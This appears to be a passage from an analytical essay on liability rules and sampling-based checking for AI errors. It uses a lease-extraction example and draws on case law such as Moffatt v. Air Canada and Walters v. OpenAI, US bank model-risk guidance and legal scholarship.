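The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Kagan explained that patrol records can mislead in both directions. If a dog fails to notice drugs, the officer usually doesn't search, so nobody learns of the mistake. If the dog signals and the officer finds nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were no longer there. In a controlled test, the organisers know where they hid the drugs, so they can recognise both kinds of error.

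The Court therefore held that judges may presume a dog's alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test, or if the dog has recently completed training that tested its skill. Defendants can challenge this by arguing that the test was too lax, the handler prompted the dog, or the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions. Aldo's certification had expired the year before the first stop, but he had since completed a 40-hour refresher course and did four hours of exercises a week. Harris did not contest the quality of that training at trial.

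For an AI system, a test on leases with known terms is like a drug dog's controlled test, and a lack of complaints is like its patrol record. Being able to challenge the test matters just as much. UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* criticises the decision because, to its author's knowledge, drug-dog training is neither regulated nor standardised, so the quality of programmes may vary greatly. AI vendors' accuracy claims have the same weakness. Harris also argued, too late for the Court to consider, that the handler might have known where the drugs were during tests. A vendor that adjusts its system after seeing the answers to the test leases gains a similar unfair advantage.

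The case supports less reliance than it might seem to. A fair probability is a much lower standard than an error rate below 0.5%. Also, when a dog signals, the officer checks whether it was right by searching the truck, but the lease team wants to use a good record as a reason not to open the lease at all.

### Bank guidance on models

Banks have long relied on software whose accuracy can decline. In April 2026 US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the statistical models banks use to estimate risks, such as the risk of a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that a bank generally validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with what later happens, and watch for deterioration. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. It should also consider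 further analysis before using the model for a new purpose. How often it validates the model depends partly on how often the model changes. The same recommendations apply to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

The guidance is not compulsory. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance, and its *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and AI agents.

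In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative AI and AI agents. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. The framework suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may reassess each use after a material change, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This framework does not bind banks either.

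A bank that uses a language model to read leases has plenty of official advice to follow but no specific federal rule on model risk. A claimant in a negligence case might still offer that advice as evidence of what careful banks do.

### Full checking first, then a sample

The lease team could turn these principles into a scheme with four steps:

1. Write down what counts as an error, which errors are severe and which kinds of lease the record will cover. Put the leases in random order.
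2. Check every lease until the bound falls below the break-even rate. This takes 750 clean checks, or about 1,190 if one of them finds an error.
3. After that, check one lease in ten at random, along with any entry that raises a red flag.
4. Return to full checking if the sample reveals an error, or if the model, its instructions or the type of lease changes.

If all goes well, the team makes 750 checks at first and 925 later, at a cost of $33,500 instead of $200,000. This gives the team the kind of measured basis that Opinion 512 asks lawyers to have before they check less, and it adds a sample size, which the opinion omits. Even so, if the error rate were just under 0.5%, about 43 wrong entries would remain among the last 9,250 leases.

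After an error, the team should continue full checking until the whole record, including the error, supports the bound again. If the first error appears on the 1,050th check, for example, this takes about 140 more clean checks. The team should not restart the count from zero, because that makes a lucky pass much more likely. A system whose error rate is exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing the first 750 checks, but if the count restarts after every error, it has roughly a 90% chance of passing 750 in a row at some point in 10,000 leases. Even with a running total, looking at the results repeatedly raises the chance of a lucky pass above 5%, so a team that wants a strict guarantee should fix the number of checks beforehand.

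After an update, an old record is weak evidence about the new version, but the leases behind it are still useful. The team has already read 750 of them, so it can run the new version on those leases and use ordinary software to compare the results with the corrected entries. People need to open only the leases where the two differ. This is far cheaper than spending another $15,000, but it will not reveal errors that the readers missed the first time and the new version repeats.

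### Where the scheme can fail

Sampling is slow to detect a problem. If the lease team checks one lease in ten and finds 80% of the errors in those it checks, each error has an 8% chance of discovery. On average, the team misses 11 or 12 errors before it catches one, whatever the error rate. It can still go back and check the affected leases if it has not yet printed the offering document. Sampling after the fact suits a hospital much less, because the hospital cannot go back and correct errors for patients it has already treated.

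The scheme can also penalise a good system. With an error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the break-even rate, there is still about a 50% chance that the sample of 925 will reveal an error and trigger more full checking. The team might then be tempted to relax the rule, or to try several rules and keep the one that requires the least work. This weakens the guarantee, because the more rules the team tries, the more likely one is to look safe by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method that uses experts' marks on a set of pilot answers to test all the candidate rules together. Of the rules that pass, it picks the one expected to release the most answers without review. The team could set a 5% limit on the chance of choosing a rule whose released answers have an error rate above 0.5%, but the guarantee would cover only leases like those in the pilot.

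Reviewers who decide for themselves how much to check may not follow a graded scheme. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, drafts of financial figures to check and told it how often such drafts were wrong. The reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews checked no lines. At 5%, where neither checking everything nor checking nothing had much advantage, 54% checked every line. This is sensible for any single draft, because a check is either worthwhile or it isn't. But a reviewer that checks nothing also stops adding to the track record, so nobody would notice if the error rate rose. The experiment tested only one model, and people may behave differently, but it would be safer for someone else to choose a sample of leases for the reviewers to read.

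Reviewers also have a reason not to report errors, since one report can force their colleagues to check hundreds more leases. They might dismiss a wrong renewal date as a formatting problem. Agreeing on a written definition of an error before the checking starts makes this harder. The team can also plant a few known errors in each batch to see whether reviewers still find and report mistakes after a long run of correct entries.

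## Full responsibility, a safe harbour or a sliding scale

Even if the lease team's sampling scheme works as planned, it could leave about 43 wrong entries in the table, costing investors about $215,000. Under full responsibility, the team would have to pay for these errors however carefully it had checked. Under a safe harbour, the team would not have to pay if it had taken specified steps. Under a reasonable care standard, which works as a sliding scale, a court would decide afterwards whether the team had checked enough in the circumstances.

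Suppose the error rate is 1% and the safe harbour requires the team to read 500 leases chosen at random and correct any errors it finds:

| Rule | Leases checked | Errors left | Team pays | Investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility | 10,000 | 20 | $300,000 | Nothing |
| Safe harbour | 500 | 96 | $10,000 | $480,000 |
| Reasonable care | 10,000 | 20 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

At an error rate of 0.2%, a full check isn't worth its cost under any of the rules, so the rules differ mainly in who pays for the remaining errors.

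### Full responsibility

A team that pays for every error will make any check that costs less than the losses it prevents. An investor only has to prove that an entry was wrong and caused a loss, so no court needs to judge the quality of the review. The team also has a reason to prevent errors in ways a court would never notice, such as improving its instructions to the system. Lawyers already bear nearly full responsibility for false citations.

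The rule fails if the team cannot pay. A firm could exploit this by giving the work to a subsidiary with few assets, which would go bankrupt after a large claim. Lawmakers could require insurance, but that would add costs. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article arguing that strict liability for companies that distribute AI would make it substantially more expensive to compensate injured people through insurance. Users' premiums would probably rise for the same reason.

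Full responsibility also gives a team a reason to hide an error it discovers after the offering. If the rule covered only AI output, a team could avoid it by typing the table by hand, even if typing produced twice as many errors.

### A safe harbour

Under the safe harbour in the example, the team would read 500 leases and stop, even if it found enough errors to suggest that many more remained. To claim protection, it would need evidence of how it chose the leases, who read them and what they found. Investors would bear the losses from the remaining errors. The rule is predictable and cheap to apply, which helps small firms that cannot afford a long trial about what was reasonable.

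A team could game the safe harbour by drawing its sample before a batch of difficult leases arrives, or by having reviewers skim. A regulator could prevent much of this by protecting only teams whose samples support an error rate below 0.5%. This team would need about 750 checks with no errors to qualify. The protection could lapse when the vendor changes the model or the team learns of a red flag. But the regulator would have to set a suitable limit for each kind of task and keep it up to date.

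A court could instead presume that a team was careful if it took the specified steps, and let investors challenge that. This is how the US Supreme Court treats drug dogs that have passed a controlled test. Investors could win by showing that the sample was unrepresentative, or that reviewers spent ten seconds on each lease. The team would have less certainty, but it would also have less to gain from gaming the steps.

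### Reasonable care

Reasonable care requires the most evidence. The parties may dispute the error rate, the detection rate, the likely losses and what similar firms do, usually through expert witnesses. Fathom objects that courts set the standard only after someone has suffered harm, and that the judges and jurors who set it are not experts. Their lack of expertise matters less for a misread rent figure, which any juror can understand, than for a diagnosis based on thousands of measurements.

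The need to prove causation creates a problem because it makes skipping a check legally safer when people are worse at finding the error. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant usually has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. An investor can show this if the team skipped a check that finds 80% of errors, but not if it skipped one that finds only 31%, the rate in the emissions experiment for errors that broke the task's definitions.

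In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that the duty of care in effect disappears if nobody can ever prove causation. English courts have already made an exception in asbestos cases where science cannot show which exposure caused the harm, holding defendants liable for materially increasing the risk. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, a summary of the taskforce's January 2026 draft, reports that courts might extend such principles beyond personal injury. The lease team could then be liable for skipping even the 31% check if that check was worth its cost.

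Firms can also game a reasonable care standard by keeping the customary amount of checking low, as the mortgage banks did, or by not measuring how often their systems fail.

### Errors that users cannot detect

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that negligence law is hard to apply when users cannot tell whether an AI system is wrong. People can breach a duty of care only if more care would have prevented the harm.

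Selbst distinguishes AI that copies human abilities from AI that is meant to exceed them. A person can easily tell whether a vision system has correctly identified a bus. But if a medical system finds patterns that no doctor can see and diagnoses a rare disease the doctor had not considered, the doctor has no principled basis for accepting or rejecting the diagnosis. A mistake may come to light only when it harms the patient. If the system recommends a personalised treatment, even a bad outcome may not reveal a mistake, because nobody knows how the patient would have done on another treatment.

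Selbst concludes that courts would have to ask whether it was reasonable to use the system in the first place. If it was, then blaming the user for missing an undetectable error "turns negligence into strict liability". AI could therefore leave more of the injured without compensation, even if it reduces the number of injuries.

Explanations of how a system works solve only part of this problem. Selbst describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, probably because these patients sought help earlier and received emergency treatment, but treating them as low-risk would be dangerous. Doctors could spot this because both conditions affect breathing. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, they would not have known whether to believe it.

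Selbst also doubts that courts will quickly learn what careful use looks like. Companies keep failures secret, systems behave differently on different data, and the technology may change before the law catches up. Selbst therefore favours requiring AI to be transparent and interpretable, and suggests safe harbours or tax incentives for companies that share information about failures.

The argument is strongest for predictions that nobody can check in time. It barely applies to the lease table, because anyone can check the table against the lease. The argument also gives too little weight to testing. A hospital can run a system on past patients whose diagnoses it knows, and measure the error rate without understanding how the system works. That rate can show whether the hospital should use the system and whether doctors should order another test before acting on its diagnoses, though it won't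 reveal which future diagnoses are wrong.

The UK taskforce's draft gives courts similar discretion. HSF Kramer explain that when a professional could not realistically have checked an AI system's output, a court might accept that monitoring has limits, or might decide that the professional should not have used AI at all.

### Using AI as an agent

Ayres and Balkin are more concerned that people will use AI to lower their responsibility. They would treat the user like a principal and the AI system like an agent, so that nobody could reduce the care they owe by replacing a person with software. A financial adviser who owes clients the highest standard of care would still owe it if a program gave the advice. People would also be liable for negligently using a badly trained or supervised system.

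English law, as the taskforce describes it, does not fully meet this standard. Vicarious liability covers a trainee's careless mistakes but not an AI system's, so a firm that chose and supervised the system carefully may not be liable in negligence. A firm that replaces its trainees with software could therefore shift losses to its clients. Lawmakers could prevent this by making the firm liable for any AI error that would have been careless if an employee had made it.

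Ayres and Balkin argue that people who use language models to write about others must take reasonable steps to verify the content before publishing it. They also argue that it may one day be reasonable to rely on a model without verifying everything, if it rarely invents facts. They do not say how low the error rate would have to be. The break-even rate could set that threshold for each use, such as 0.5% for the lease table.

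Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a numerical standard for the system itself. An AI system would count as negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same work. Suppose people type half of all lease tables and get 2% of entries wrong, while AI systems produce the other half and get 1% wrong. The combined rate is 1.5%, so a system that gets 1.2% wrong would pass. If AI systems produced 90% of the tables, the combined rate would fall to 1.1% and the same system would fail.

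This is a sensible test of whether a system is good enough to use, but it does not show how much of its output to check. A system with a 1% error rate would pass in both cases, even though the lease team ought to check every entry at that rate.

Some scholars think the law already expects too much of the person checking. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin observes that regulators have instinctively turned to humans to control AI's risks. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people who oversee a system to those outside that process, and notes that contracts often shield the companies that create AI products. Automation bias may cause a reviewer to miss errors that better design would have prevented. But developers do not know how every customer will use their system, so freeing users from all liability would encourage careless uses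 that only the user could have avoided.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute (ALI), whose summaries of US law influence many courts, is writing principles on civil liability for AI because there are too few decided cases to restate. Geistfeld leads the work with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. The ALI's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a meeting on 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft. Geistfeld expects the project to take at least a decade, though courts may cite drafts before then.

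The first part of the project covers companies that provide AI and leaves users' liability for "round two". The project is also limited to bodily injury and property damage, so it would not cover the lease investors' losses.

Its treatment of providers still suggests how to divide responsibility. Geistfeld assigns each duty to the company that can carry it out. Only the developer of the underlying model chooses its original training data. A company that adapts the model for law firms may choose further data, and whoever runs the finished service can monitor it. By the same reasoning, the lease team should be responsible for comparing entries with the leases, because it has the leases and knows that the table will go into a prospectus.

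Geistfeld also has a partial answer to the problem of opaque systems. When an AI agent does work that people used to do, such as carrying out a financial transaction, a court can ask whether a reasonable person would have behaved as the agent did. The court does not have to examine how the system works internally, just as it does not have to read a person's mind. He suspects that harder cases will need targeted rules of strict liability. The reasonable-person test helps an injured person show that the system behaved badly, but it does not show that a doctor who relied on the system could have known.

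Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* also defends negligence as the main basis of liability, but argues that courts should expand it. Developers would owe a duty of care for some economic and emotional injuries when their models behave much like a person committing a serious wrong. An ordinary error such as misreading a rent would probably not qualify.

### When the user does not have to check

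In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought tickets for C$1,630.36 and later applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

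In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He added that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of the site against another.

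Moffatt had no reason to trust the linked page more than the chatbot, and Air Canada could correct the chatbot for every customer at once. These facts explain the ruling better than the effort of checking does, since Moffatt could have found the error with one click. A travel agent who already knew the rule would have had a weaker claim.

An English court might not reach the same result. According to HSF Kramer, no English authority establishes that an AI tool can make a statement on a company's behalf for this kind of claim. A court is more likely to accept that it can if the company presents the chatbot as its authorised representative. Whether the customer's reliance was reasonable could depend on how the company marketed the tool, whether the tool was meant for consumers or professionals, and whether the company disclosed its use of AI. Mills & Reeve add that, under the final statement,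 courts are less likely to find non-commercial users partly at fault for their own losses.

### Warnings and a doubtful reader

Warnings mattered more in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation, and Walters sued OpenAI.

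The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reasoning that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed the claim "without attempting to verify it". Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent answers. The lawsuit was also more recent than the information available to that version of ChatGPT. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Riehl established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

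The case is a weak precedent for someone who believed an AI system and lost money, because Riehl did not believe the output and Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI was careless. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to invent facts, but the court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been.

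Walters was also not the person who used ChatGPT. A warning may persuade one reader to check a claim, but it does not protect the claim's subject if the next reader believes it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that as people trust AI more, courts will find it harder to assume that readers do not take its output as fact.

### Error rates and general instructions to verify

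A notice that users should check important answers does not help them decide which answers to check. If the lease team followed the notice literally, the team would spend $200,000 checking the output of a system that costs $10,000 to run. When a vendor knows that hardly any customers will do this, the notice mainly shifts the blame from the vendor to the customer.

Ayres and Balkin hold that a warning does not excuse careless design. Geistfeld argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) that consumers adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to be free of risk, so an injury alone does not show that the product malfunctioned. The two views are compatible if a warning has to be specific to count as adequate. For instance, a vendor could warn that its current version misses 10% of termination rights in scanned leases with handwritten amendments,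 so that the lease team would know which leases to read.

There is a good case for requiring developers to publish error rates. If 1,000 firms each spent $15,000 on 750 checks, they would spend $15 million to learn much the same thing. A developer could run one large test of each version and publish the error rate for each task, the number of cases and the kinds of error. Each firm would then need only a smaller test to confirm that the results hold for its own documents. Developers could still choose flattering tests, so someone independent should select the documents and keep the answers secret.

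Existing disclosure laws have a different purpose. Geistfeld explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose the safety measures they use for powerful models. The lease team could not learn from those disclosures how often a system misses a termination right.

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask the vendor to guarantee a level of accuracy. In the taskforce's view, a developer breaks the contract if its system falls below a guaranteed level, even if the developer took every care. The vendor, who can improve the system for all its customers, is then fully responsible for the excess errors.

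### When it becomes careless not to use AI

A professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI. According to the taskforce's final statement, quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, this depends on whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" should have used it. Courts would look to professional guidance and expert evidence.

This duty will probably arise first where AI provides a second check. If lawyers have already read a contract, they risk little by having an AI system look for clauses they missed. A false alarm wastes a minute. If the system also misses a clause, they are no worse off unless they read less carefully because they expected it to catch their mistakes. A duty to let the system replace their own reading is much harder to justify, because the system would need a good track record on similar contracts.

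Once a system is reliable, a reviewer also needs a good reason to overrule it. Suppose a system and a reviewer each decide whether a lease clause lets the tenant leave early. The system is right 99% of the time, the reviewer is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the system is right about 84% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs more than a differing opinion to overrule the system, such as an amendment that it never received.

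Requiring reviewers to justify only their disagreements would give them another reason to accept whatever the system produced. For important entries, they should therefore also note the clause that confirms the output.

### What a record of diligence should contain

Under full responsibility, a record of careful checking is no defence against investors, but it can help the team recover its losses from the vendor. The team should keep the contract and any accuracy guarantee, the version it used, the documents it supplied and the output it received. Under a safe harbour, the team also needs dated proof of every required step.

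Under reasonable care, the record has to explain the team's decisions as well:

- what the output was for and how much an error could cost
- why the team chose the system, and how that version performed in tests
- which entries reviewers checked, and against what source
- which errors they found, including planted ones, and how many planted errors they missed
- which red flags appeared and how the team resolved them
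- what the team left unchecked, and why

Missing evidence can decide a case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way before taxes and charges. HSF Kramer note that English courts may also fill gaps in the evidence about an AI system's behaviour with assumptions.

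The main objection to relying on records is that they can reward paperwork, as law firms' review policies can. A reviewer can tick 10,000 boxes without opening a lease. This problem is worst under a safe harbour, where a firm only has to prove that it completed the steps. It is smallest under full responsibility, because completing forms doesn't reduce what the firm owes investors.

Records are more useful if someone else can test them. For $2,000, an outsider could reread 100 randomly chosen leases that the team had marked as checked and count the remaining errors. The results of planted-error tests are also better evidence than a signature, but if reviewers found only 31% of the planted errors, investors will use that figure against the firm. Firms will stop running such tests if courts treat a bad result as proof of carelessness. Courts could avoid this by treating the test as part of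 reasonable care and finding a firm careless only if it ignored the result.
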